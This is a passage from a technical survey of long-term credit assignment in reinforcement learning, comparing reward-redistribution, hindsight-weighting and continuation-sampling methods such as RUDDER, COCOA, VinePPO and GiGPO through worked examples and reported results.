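| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, where the reward arrives only at the end of a turn, RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins. In Venture, RUDDER rewarded the agent for entering a room that contained treasure.

In other games, the predictor lowered the final score, from about 103,000 to 23,000 in Gopher and from about 32,000 to 15,000 in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most failures to the LSTM, which learned too slowly in Breakout, produced false rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels of Qbert. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored zero because the agent never found a reward to redistribute.

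To save computing time, the Atari version trained the LSTM on stretches of 512 steps, so for the longest delays it also relied on PPO's critic to estimate the rewards beyond the end of each stretch. These results are from 2018 and compare against a PPO agent of that time, so they are mainly of historical interest.

Selvakumar's experiment suggests that a neural network can be a slow way to find a simple dependence. In the experiment, an agent decides at the first step whether to repair a watch, and the outcome arrives 50 steps later. Selvakumar's method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state change more often after one action than after the other. It then averages the returns that follow each decision. Over 20 runs, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to choose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. But the test needs a state described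 by a few separate numbers, so it couldn't replace RUDDER's predictor in a game played from images.

### Learning the step rewards directly

RUDDER predicts the return and then takes differences. Liu and colleagues instead train a network to output a reward r̂ₜ at each step, so that the rewards add up to the return:

minimize (G − Σₜ r̂ₜ)²

Each new reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything up to step t but not on later events. Liu and colleagues compute these rewards with a Transformer, and the agent learns from them. They can also add back the part of the return that the new rewards don't account for, which makes the policy gradient correct on average even when the network is inaccurate. On a simulated walking robot, this correction made learning more reliable when the network fitted the returns poorly.

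Many sets of rewards fit the returns equally well, but not all of them remove the delay. In the potion example, the network could add 0.2 at the step when the agent drinks, or 0.002 at each of the hundred steps when the mark is on the screen. The total is the same in every episode. Rewarding the agent when it drinks removes the delay, but spreading the reward over the fight leaves an average delay of about fifty steps. RUDDER is less likely to spread the reward this way because it trains every prediction against the final return, so the prediction should rise as soon as the agent drinks.

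Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that normally receive a reward at every step, such as one for forward speed. They withheld these rewards and gave the agent only the total at the end. After 5 million steps, a two-legged walker scored 3,217 with learned rewards and 266 with ordinary PPO, and a one-legged hopper scored 1,462 compared with 437. These tasks suit the method because the return is a sum of step rewards, and most of them come soon after the movement that earned them. The tasks don't test whether the method can credit an early choice that affects the reward only much later.

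The sum is also expensive to compute when an episode has a thousand steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, therefore pick K of the T steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply by T/K:

minimize (G − (T/K) Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))², summed over the K chosen steps

They prove that, on average, this loss equals the full loss plus a penalty on the variance of the estimated sum. The penalty favors rewards spread evenly over the episode, which narrows the choice among the many solutions. When K = 1, each state and action receives the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by T.

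Spreading reward evenly works poorly when a single choice is decisive. Suppose the potion leaves no mark and the method samples 10 of the 101 steps. When the sample includes the potion, the method multiplies the potion's reward by about 10, so the best fit credits drinking with only 0.01 instead of 0.1. If the effects of different steps are independent, their credits all shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order. But the potion's small reward may then be hard to detect among errors in the rewards for the other 100 steps.

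Ren and colleagues used the same kind of robot tasks, with up to 1,000 steps per episode, K = 64 and 30 runs per task. Their method generally learned faster than RUDDER and reached better policies. The learning algorithm may explain part of the difference, since their agent could reuse old episodes, while RUDDER needs episodes from the current policy. The version with the variance penalty beat the version without it in most tasks.

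Two papers extend this approach. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a statistical model that allows rewards at different steps to depend on each other. It measured the correlation between neighboring rewards at 0.55 for a four-legged robot and −0.13 for a lunar lander, so assuming that rewards change smoothly would suit the robot but not the lander. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a team's final reward among its members as well as among the steps.

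### Sending credit back through memory

Hung and colleagues, whose experiments with apples and colored squares showed how unrelated rewards hide an early choice, proposed a remedy called Temporal Value Transport. Their agent stores a record of each step and can retrieve earlier records when they seem relevant. When it strongly recalls a distant step k at time t, the method adds a share α of the current value estimate to the earlier reward:

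rₖ ← rₖ + αV(sₜ₊₁)

In the colored-square task, the agent recalls the square when it has to choose the matching one. The method then sends value back to the moment when the agent looked at the square, skipping the apples in between. Agents with this method learned to look for the square despite the apples.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that Temporal Value Transport may change the best policy because it adds reward instead of moving it. In the potion example, suppose the agent recalls the potion only in fights where it drank. With α = 1, drinking would receive a bonus of about 0.6, although it raises the chance of winning by only 0.2. A harmful potion would also receive a bonus, as long as the agent recalled it and still won some fights. The method also relies on the agent recalling the right moment, and an agent whose best moves don't depend on the potion has less reason to recall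 it.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, don't rely on what the agent recalls. They train a model to explain each reward by the current state and all earlier ones:

rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) Σₖ c(sₖ), summed over all earlier steps k

Here b is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, c is the contribution of an earlier state, and g controls how much earlier contributions count now. The agent receives c(s) as an extra reward when it reaches state s. If the potion leaves no mark, the model can learn a contribution of 0.2 for the state in which the agent drinks it. If the mark is still visible at the end of the fight, b alone can account for the difference and c may stay at zero, the same explaining-away problem as in RUDDER.

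With Synthetic Returns, an agent solved the Atari game Skiing 25 times faster than the best published agent at the time. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run. RUDDER did not help there, with a final score of −29,978 compared with −29,977 for plain PPO. But Synthetic Returns lacks RUDDER's guarantee, because nothing later in the episode offsets the extra rewards it adds.

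### Redistribution with language models

The reward is similarly delayed when a language model writes a long chain of reasoning and is rewarded only for the final answer. Many training methods give every token in the chain the same credit. Zhang describes an alternative called RED, which starts from a reward model, a network trained to score whole answers. RED fits a linear model to that network's internal activity to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. Training with these estimates as rewards worked better than equal credit.

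Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply RUDDER's idea to reasoning and use the language model itself as the predictor. They first divide the chain of reasoning into segments. They split it at markers such as line breaks, then merge neighboring segments in which the model was most certain of its next words. After each segment, they measure two probabilities:

- pₜ, the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it stopped reasoning there;
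- vₜ, the probability that it would write out a known correct solution from there.

The credit for segment t is then proportional to

(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + (vₜ − vₜ₋₁)

If a segment raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.6, that part of its credit is 0.1, as in the potion example. The model only has to score text that already exists, so this method takes much less compute than generating new continuations from every segment. The only randomness is in the model's own choice of words, not in an outside environment.

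Using a trained language model partly avoids the problem that the predictor must first learn how reward depends on earlier choices. The model can estimate how a line of reasoning affects the answer before this training begins, whereas RUDDER's LSTM starts untrained. These estimates still have to be reasonably accurate, and the method needs a correct answer and a worked solution for every problem.

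Ielanskyi and colleagues show that vₜ underestimates the chance of success because it counts only the known correct solutions. If the known solution uses algebra and the model starts a valid geometric proof, the probability of the algebraic solution falls, so the method may penalize a good step. They expect such cases to be rare, partly because problems in mathematics datasets usually have a single correct answer. But a problem with one answer can still have several valid solutions.

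Selvakumar tested a simpler rule for language-model agents that use software tools. The rule gives extra credit to actions that change something, such as sending a message or editing a file, and spreads that credit according to similar actions in memory. The agent trained with this rule completed 45.8% of tasks, compared with 35.4% for the agent trained by giving every token in an attempt the same credit. Selvakumar trained only one agent with each method, so the difference could be due to chance.

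## Weighting past actions by what happened later

RUDDER predicts an episode's outcome from the agent's actions, but it is also possible to predict the actions from the outcome. The potion agent drinks in 50% of all its episodes but in 60% of the episodes it wins, which suggests that drinking helps. Several methods use this comparison to assign credit. They leave each reward at the step where it occurred and use later events to decide how much it should count for each earlier action.

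### From Bayes' rule to action values

The hindsight distribution h(a|s, z) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given an outcome z observed later. In the potion example, the agent drank the potion in thirty of every fifty wins, so given a win, the probability that it drank is 0.6 and the probability that it skipped is 0.4.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (HCA), showed how to turn these probabilities into action values. By Bayes' rule,

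h(a|s, z) = π(a|s) P(z|s, a) / P(z|s)

Dividing both sides by the policy's probability gives a weight for each action:

h(a|s, z) / π(a|s) = P(z|s, a) / P(z|s)

The weight is the probability of the outcome after action a, divided by its probability under the policy's mixture of actions. If the outcome is a win, the weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for drinking and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for skipping. An action that makes no difference to the outcome has a weight of 1.

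Now let z be the return. The action value is the sum of all possible returns, each multiplied by its probability after action a. Replacing that probability with the weight times P(z|s) gives

q(s, a) = Σ z P(z|s, a) = E[G × h(a|s, G) / π(a|s)]

The average on the right includes all episodes that pass through s, whichever action the agent took there. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. In the potion example, half of all episodes end in a win, and each win counts as 1.2 wins for drinking and 0.8 wins for skipping, even if the agent skipped. The value of drinking is therefore 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the value of skipping is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

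The policy update then covers every action, not just the one the agent took:

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) × h(a|s, G)/π(a|s) × G

With θ = 0 in the potion example, ∇π is +0.25 for drinking and −0.25 for skipping. A win produces an update of 0.25 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and a loss produces none. The table compares this with REINFORCE without a baseline.

| | Drink and win | Drink and lose | Skip and win | Skip and lose | Mean | Variance |
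|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| REINFORCE | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1225 |
| Perfect hindsight model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Both updates are correct on average, but the hindsight update has about a fiftieth of the variance. It needs 4 episodes to reach two standard errors, compared with 196 for REINFORCE. Subtracting 0.5 from the return before weighting it removes the remaining variance, so every episode gives an update of exactly 0.05, as with an exact critic at λ = 0.

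The agent still needs about 96 episodes to learn that 60% of wins follow drinking, as many as a critic needs. Hindsight weighting can have an advantage over a good critic when an episode contains many unrelated rewards.

### Conditioning on returns or states

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed two versions. One conditions on the return and updates only the action that the agent took. It estimates the advantage with the ratio turned upside down:

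A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s, G)) G], averaged over episodes in which the agent took action a

After drinking the potion and winning, the factor is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about +0.17. After skipping it and winning, the factor is 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25, so the agent becomes less likely to skip even though it has just won. These factors average to the correct advantages, +0.1 and −0.1, and the method needs no value function.

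This version assumes that every action could have led to every return. Suppose the agent always wins after drinking and always loses after skipping. Losses have a return of zero, so skipping receives no blame, and the average update is half of what it should be. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) notes that the return version is biased in many relevant environments. The return version also handles unrelated rewards poorly, because the return adds them together and the model must infer from the total whether the agent drank.

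The other version weights each reward separately, using the state in which the reward arrived. Let R₀ be the reward that immediately follows the action, and Rₖ the reward k steps later in state sₖ. Then

q(s, a) = E[R₀|s, a] + E[Σ γᵏ × h(a|s, sₖ)/π(a|s) × Rₖ], summed over k ≥ 1

If the agent is equally likely to reach sₖ after any action, the weight is 1 for every action and the reward cancels out of the policy update. Random rewards during the fight would then add no noise.

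Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small tasks, averaging 100 runs. In one task, the agent could walk along a chain of states or jump straight to the goal. The state version learned to jump faster than an ordinary policy gradient, partly because it could credit the jump in episodes where the agent had walked. In another, the first choice determined whether the agent received a reward or a penalty at the end, and every step in between looked the same and added random reward. The state version was the most robust to this noise, while the return version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient.

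The state version also learned this second task when it bootstrapped from a critic in the middle, where a perfect hindsight model would give every action a weight of 1 and so no credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the hindsight model adapted faster than the policy. When the policy favored the bad action, the model overestimated how often the agent had taken it. Learning depended on this error, which assigned most of the blame to the bad action.

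### When the state reveals the action

Meulemans and colleagues showed that the state version often reduces to REINFORCE. Suppose the potion's mark stays on the screen until the end of the fight. The final state then shows whether the agent drank, so the hindsight probability is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the other, and the weights are 2 and 0. A win after drinking gives an update of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and a win after skipping gives −0.5, as in REINFORCE.

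Unrelated rewards cause the same problem, because every random reward during the fight comes in a state that shows the mark, and the method credits it entirely to the choice the agent made. The mark therefore makes this form of hindsight useless, even though it makes the early choice easier for a critic to value.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two updates are identical when each sequence of actions leads deterministically to a different state. The problem is less severe when states reveal only part of the past, but it is common in tasks with images or continuous measurements, where almost any action leaves some trace. The policy needs this detail to act well, even though it makes credit harder to assign.

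Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with a rewarding outcome u. This can be the reward itself or a description of the object that produced it. The contribution of an action is

w(s, a, u) = h(a|s, u)/π(a|s) − 1

If u is the reward for winning, the contribution is +0.2 for drinking and −0.2 for skipping, with or without a mark on the screen. For a random reward that doesn't depend on the potion, it is zero. With no discount, the update for a decision in state s, where the agent took action a₀, is

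∇log π(a₀|s) R₀ + Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Σ w(s, a, uₖ) Rₖ, summed over k ≥ 1

If the contributions are exact, this update is correct on average as long as u contains all the information needed to predict the reward. Any further information in u can only add variance, which Meulemans and colleagues prove for a simplified case with one decision and one rewarded step. In that case, variance is lowest when conditioning on the reward, higher with more detailed outcomes, higher still with states, and highest with REINFORCE.

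Extra detail in u does harm because each update makes the exact outcome the agent observed more likely. If u includes the agent's remaining health, the update after a win with 31 health makes wins with 31 health more likely and wins with 30 less likely. These changes cancel over many episodes, but they add noise to each update.

Sometimes the reward alone doesn't identify the event that produced it. Suppose the agent also picks up a coin worth 1 in every fight. A reward of 1 may come from the coin or from the win, and the probability that the agent drank, given such a reward, falls from 0.6 to 0.53. The model has to learn a weaker dependence that mixes two unrelated events. A second version of COCOA avoids this by training a network to predict rewards and using the network's internal features to distinguish their sources.

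Meulemans and colleagues tested both versions on a one-dimensional form of Key-to-Door, with the key and the door 100 apart. With exact contributions, the reward version solved the task almost immediately, as did a policy gradient with exact action values. Both versions of HCA did only slightly better than REINFORCE. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so the state version credited the key for every apple.

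When the agents had to learn these quantities with neural networks, both versions of COCOA learned faster than all the other methods, including the one that used action values. An action-value network has to predict the total reward from apples and treasure together, whereas COCOA's model only has to learn that the key doesn't affect the apples. COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable as the distance increased, while the other methods got worse. When one kind of apple had the same reward as the treasure, the reward version did noticeably worse, but the feature version still did well.

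Continuously varying rewards can still reveal too much. Suppose a win brings 1 plus the fraction of health left, and the potion affects that fraction so strongly that each total occurs after only one of the two choices. The weights are then 2 and 0 again. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating the reward as slightly random, so that similar rewards count as the same outcome.

### Noise in the immediate reward

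COCOA uses hindsight for later rewards but not for the immediate reward R₀, which it multiplies by ∇log π as REINFORCE does. This avoids having to learn the separate model that the original state version needed to predict the immediate reward. Ramesh and colleagues found that handling R₀ this way can undo much of the benefit of hindsight.

One example is the 50-step umbrella task described earlier, in which random rewards obscure a final reward of +0.02 or −0.02 for the first choice. The forecast and the final reward together determine which choice the agent made. With a perfect hindsight model and a policy that chooses each option with equal probability, the final reward contributes +0.01 to the update for the first choice in every episode, with no variance.

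COCOA then adds the random reward from the first step, multiplied by +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the agent's choice. This term averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.05, five times the signal. To tell the right choice from the wrong one, the agent would need about 100 episodes for each forecast instead of one. COCOA adds similar noise at every later step, where the agent's actions make no difference, and the same network weights produce all these actions. This problem was less visible in Meulemans and colleagues' version of Key-to-Door because the step with the key had no random reward.

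Ramesh and colleagues' correction, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), includes the immediate reward in the weighted sum:

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Σ γᵏ × h(a|s, Rₖ)/π(a|s) × Rₖ, summed over k ≥ 0

The sum starts at k = 0 instead of k = 1. A random immediate reward has a weight of 1 for every action and cancels out. Bayes' rule shows that the update is right on average, by the same steps as for the return.

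The variance proof considers a task with a single decision followed immediately by a reward, where COCOA is the same as REINFORCE. Once the state and reward are known, the only remaining uncertainty is which action the agent took. R-HCA's update is the average of COCOA's update over that uncertainty. The law of total variance then gives

Var(COCOA) = Var(R-HCA) + E[Var(COCOA | s, R)]

The last term can't be negative, so R-HCA's variance is never higher. The potion example confirms this if the result of the fight arrives immediately after the choice. Given a win, the REINFORCE update is +0.5 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 with probability 0.4, which has a variance of 0.24. Given a loss, the update is always zero, so its variance is zero. The two variances average 0.12, which is exactly the difference between 0.1225 and 0.0025. If a hundred decisions come before the result, COCOA and R-HCA give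 the potion the same credit and differ only at the last decision of the fight.

Ramesh and colleagues extend the proof to tasks in which the only reward comes at the end. They also measured each method's variance in a simulated choice between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 samples, the variance was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA.

The guarantee doesn't cover tasks with rewards at several steps. In one counterexample, every action earns 1 immediately and then leads to a reward of −5 or −15. COCOA's term for the immediate reward happens to offset some of the variation from the later one, so its variance is lower than R-HCA's (36.2 versus 44.4). This offset is less likely to matter when the important choices and the noisy rewards occur at different steps, as they mostly do in the umbrella task.

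With a perfect hindsight model, R-HCA learned the umbrella task much faster than COCOA. In an experiment with ten runs per method, it also learned faster when both trained their models alongside the policy. Both methods outperformed actor-critic agents with λ set to 0, 0.8 and 1. A hindsight method conditioned on states did no better than the actor-critics. The umbrella task suits R-HCA particularly well, and in other tests its lead over an actor-critic disappeared when there was little delay or noise.

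### A baseline that accounts for luck

Hindsight can also improve the baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly but wins because a teammate she has just met is excellent. REINFORCE would reinforce her mistakes. An ordinary baseline can't prevent this, because nobody knew before the game how good the teammate was. After the game, a baseline that includes the teammate's skill would predict a win, and Alice's play would get almost no credit.

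Let Φ be information from the rest of the episode. Counterfactual Credit Assignment uses it in the baseline:

∇log π(a|s) × (G − v(s, Φ))

This gradient estimate is right on average if Φ is independent of the action, given the state. Any baseline requires ∇log π to average to zero. Because this baseline depends on Φ, the average must be zero within each group of episodes that share the same Φ, which holds if the agent drinks equally often in every group.

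The enemy's strength meets this condition. In the earlier example with weak and strong enemies, the critic needed it as a hidden input. Here, the agent can infer it from the fight and get the same benefit. If the fight also includes random rewards at 50 steps, the baseline can subtract their sum, and the number of episodes falls from about 20,000 to 96.

The potion's mark does not meet the condition. A baseline that uses the mark is 0.6 after drinking and 0.4 after skipping, so the return minus the baseline averages zero in both cases and the potion gets no credit. Including the result of the fight is worse, because the baseline then equals the return every time and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent treats everything as chance.

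The baseline can use information Φ that depends on the action if it is multiplied by π(a|s)/P(a|s, Φ). This correction removes the bias but can increase the variance. Setting Φ to the return gives the return version of HCA. When Φ is independent of the action, no correction is needed, and G − v(s, Φ) never has higher variance than G − v(s), which uses an ordinary value function.

Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract a suitable Φ from the whole episode. The training penalizes errors in predicting the return. A second network predicts the action from the state and Φ, and the training also penalizes differences between this prediction and the policy's own probabilities. The aim is for Φ to keep everything that helps predict the return except information about the action.

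They tested this on a version of Key-to-Door in which the ten apples are worth either 1 each or 10 each, depending on the episode, and opening the door is worth 1. An ordinary baseline is 55 for an agent that collects every apple but normally ignores the key. The table shows the resulting advantage estimates.

| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key, ordinary baseline | 46 | −44 |
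| No key, ordinary baseline | 45 | −45 |
| Key, hindsight baseline | 1 | 1 |
| No key, hindsight baseline | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary estimates mostly reflect the value of the apples. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while Counterfactual Credit Assignment solved the task quickly and consistently. One version of the network gave most weight to the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, when the rewards arrived, and very little to the step with the door, as the independence condition requires.

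In practice, Φ is never perfectly independent of the action. In a simpler task with very little noise, the method did worse than an ordinary policy gradient because Φ still contained traces of the action, so the baseline attributed some of the agent's own success to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

*Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures luck by how high the return ranks among the returns that usually follow the same action. Suppose the return is the agent's health at the end of the fight. The agent drinks and finishes with 30, which is better than its result in 70% of the fights where it drinks. If 22 has the same rank among the fights where it skips drinking, the baseline is the average of 30 and 22, which is 26, and drinking gets an advantage of +4. The method doesn't need a penalty for traces of the action, but it is unbiased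 only if the estimated ranks are exact, whereas an ordinary baseline is unbiased even when it is inaccurate.

In a Key-to-Door task with random rewards at every step of the middle phase, this method learned to open the door and Counterfactual Credit Assignment did not. An agent that learned the same distributions but used only their mean as a baseline also succeeded, so the improvement came partly from learning the distributions. A variant that also used later observations learned faster. In another task, the environment revealed the amount of noise in each reward after the agent chose, and only the two methods that could use this information solved the task reliably.

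### Learning hindsight while the policy changes

The main objection to hindsight weighting is that the hindsight distribution depends on the policy, so the agent has to relearn it as the policy improves. Suppose a model learns from an agent that drinks the potion half the time, and the agent then starts drinking it with probability 0.9. The correct probability that it drank, given a win, is now 0.93, which gives weights of 1.03 for drinking and 0.69 for skipping. An outdated model would still predict 0.6 for drinking and 0.4 for skipping, which gives weights of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.4/0.1 = 4, so every win would push the agent to skip the potion.

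An outdated critic usually does less harm here. The value of the fight after drinking doesn't depend on how often the agent drinks, so it stays at 0.6 until the agent's play in the fight changes. Ramesh and colleagues note that researchers typically train hindsight models only on the latest episodes, so they can't reliably reuse older episodes. Meulemans and colleagues note that a model conditioned on rewards learns only from the rewards the agent receives, so it has little to learn from when wins are rare.

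A partial remedy is to predict only a correction to the current policy. In the potion example, Bayes' rule gives

odds of having drunk, given a win = policy's odds of drinking × 0.6/0.4

The correction multiplies the odds of drinking by 1.5, whatever the policy. If the probability of drinking is 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. If it is 0.9, the odds rise from 9 to 13.5, which is a probability of 0.93. A model that has learned this factor remains correct as the agent drinks more often.

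Ramesh and colleagues use a version with a learned gate g between 0 and 1:

h = softmax(g × f + (1 − g) × log π)

Here f is the network's own prediction, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. When g is 0, the model returns the policy's probabilities, so every weight is 1 and the rewards cancel out of the update. This lets a model that has found no connection give no credit instead of wrong credit.

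The remedy doesn't help when the effect of the choice itself changes. If the agent gets better at fighting, so that it wins with probability 0.9 after drinking and 0.8 after skipping, the factor falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. The model then has to relearn the factor from new fights.

Small probabilities cause another problem because the method divides by them. If the policy skips the potion 1% of the time and the model estimates 3%, the weight for skipping is 3 when the true weight might be 1. Ramesh and colleagues cap the weights at 10, which prevents the largest errors but biases the update whenever the true weight is above 10. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) proposes a more stable way to estimate the ratio for the return version.

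## Comparing continuations in language-model agents

Hindsight methods work out an early action's credit from finished episodes. An agent that can return to the moment of the choice can also measure that credit directly, by continuing from there several times and counting how often it succeeds. Few environments allow this, but a language model that works only with text can do it easily because its state is the text so far.

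A language model working as an agent acts in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a note to itself, and then reads the result. Zhang says these tasks usually take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so a good search in the first turn, like the potion, can be rewarded only much later.

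### One score for a whole attempt

Many of these agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes G attempts at the same question, and attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Every token that the model wrote in attempt i gets this same advantage. The update is similar to PPO's, but the group's average replaces the critic as the baseline. This saves a lot of memory, since the critic and its optimizer take up 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

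Suppose an agent has to find the year in which a company changed its name, and makes four attempts.

| Attempt | First search | Later turns | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the company's history | Reads the year correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Finds the company's history | Copies the wrong year | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Finds nothing useful | Guesses correctly | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Finds nothing useful | Guesses wrongly | 0 | −1 |

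The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO therefore penalizes the good search in attempt 2 as heavily as the copying mistake, and it rewards a useless search in attempt 3. The good search gets +1 once and −1 once, so the model learns nothing about how to search from this group.

Over many groups, the good search receives more credit on average because it leads to the right answer more often. But the signal is as noisy as REINFORCE's, so if the search helped as much as the potion does, detecting the benefit would again take about 96 attempts.

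GRPO also changes how much each question counts. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that very easy and very hard tasks can therefore produce disproportionately large updates. If every attempt has the same result, all the advantages are zero.

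### Judging a step by what follows

Suppose the model answers correctly 50% of the time from the start, 80% of the time after a good search and 20% of the time after a useless one. The credit for each step can then be the change in the chance of success.

| Attempt | Credit for the first search | Credit for the later turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
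| 4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The good search now gets the same positive credit whether or not the model makes a mistake later. Each row's credits still add up to the reward minus 0.5. An exact critic would give these credits, but the chances are again hard to estimate.

GRPO's success is an argument against trying to assign credit accurately. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that methods that treat all tokens equally often perform well, although accurate credit should matter according to reinforcement learning theory. They suspected that the critics used with language models were too poor to show the benefit.

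### Sampling fresh continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic with new samples. From each intermediate state s, the current model writes K continuations, and the average of their rewards is the value estimate:

V̂(s) = (1/K) Σ R(continuation k)

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The model trains only on the original attempt, using these advantages, and not on the continuations. The policy gradient is correct on average even with K = 1, and a larger K makes it less noisy. To save computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate one advantage for each reasoning step, such as a line of a solution, and use it for every token in that step.

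They tested VinePPO on grade-school and competition mathematics problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and K = 9. With both models, it reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and about two thirds with the large one.

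Comparing VinePPO with PPO isolates the effect of credit assignment because the two methods differed only in their value estimates. To find where PPO's critic failed, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the true value of many intermediate steps with 256 continuations each. For most of training, the critic was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though it explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, a standard measure of how well a critic is trained. Its errors also grew later in the solution, where the text was less like its training data, while VinePPO's errors shrank because the outcome was closer to settled.

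Estimating an advantage from fresh continuations can take more samples than REINFORCE. In the potion example, nine fights from before the choice and nine from after it give an advantage estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.23, when the true advantage is 0.1. The agent would need to average about 22 such estimates, or about 400 fights, for an advantage of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, compared with 96 fights for REINFORCE. Fresh continuations help more when an attempt contains many steps that don't matter. GRPO gives all of these steps the full advantage of the attempt, while VinePPO gives them close to zero wherever the outcome is already settled. Kazemnejad and colleagues add that an agent starting from random behavior should use its computation to gather more experience, whereas an already capable model gains more from accurate updates.

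### Comparing actions from a repeated state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), the method that Feng and colleagues proposed, gets step-level comparisons without any new samples. Agents working on the same task often return to the same web page or room, so their attempts already contain different actions taken from the same state. GiGPO collects these actions into a group and compares the discounted returns that followed:

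Aˢ(aₜ) = (Gₜ − mean of the returns in the group) / F

A(aₜ) = Aᴱ + ωAˢ(aₜ)

Here Aᴱ is the advantage of the whole attempt, as in GRPO, and ω is 1. F is either the standard deviation of the returns or 1. Setting F to 1 avoids the oversized updates on very easy and very hard tasks.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent on a page of search results. In one attempt, it clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page and never finds the item. With γ = 0.95 and a purchase one step after the right click, the returns are 0.95 for clicking the right item, 0.86 for clicking the wrong item and 0 for moving to the next page. With F = 1, the advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These rank the three actions correctly, but the wrong click gets most of the credit that the right click gets because the agent recovered from it.

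They trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated store with 1.1 million products. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training seeds, with F = 1 for GiGPO.

| | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
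| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

The extra calculations took about half a second in an iteration of 363 seconds.

However, GiGPO does little for the first decision. Every attempt starts from the same state, so the group for that decision contains all the attempts, and without discounting the comparison gives the same numbers as GRPO. In the four-attempt example, the good search in attempt 2 would still get −1. GiGPO helps with later decisions because it compares an action only with others taken from the same state, not with those in attempts that were already doing better or worse.

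The comparison also depends on the grouped states being the same. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) argues that the same description can hide different amounts of progress. Two agents may be in the same kitchen when only one of them has already cleaned the pan. Comparing their next actions then mixes the value of those actions with the value of earlier work. One variant, HGPO, therefore also groups steps by their recent history. When no state repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, and Feng and colleagues present GRPO's performance as a lower bound on GiGPO's.

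*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* (GACA), from September 2026, keeps both of GiGPO's advantages but changes how much each one counts at each step. It uses the model's own surprise. Let Hₜ be the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the model's response at step t, and let cₜ be Hₜ divided by its average over the attempt. Then

λₜ = min(0.5 × (1 + 0.5cₜ), 1)

Aₜ = (1 − λₜ)Aᴱ + λₜAˢ

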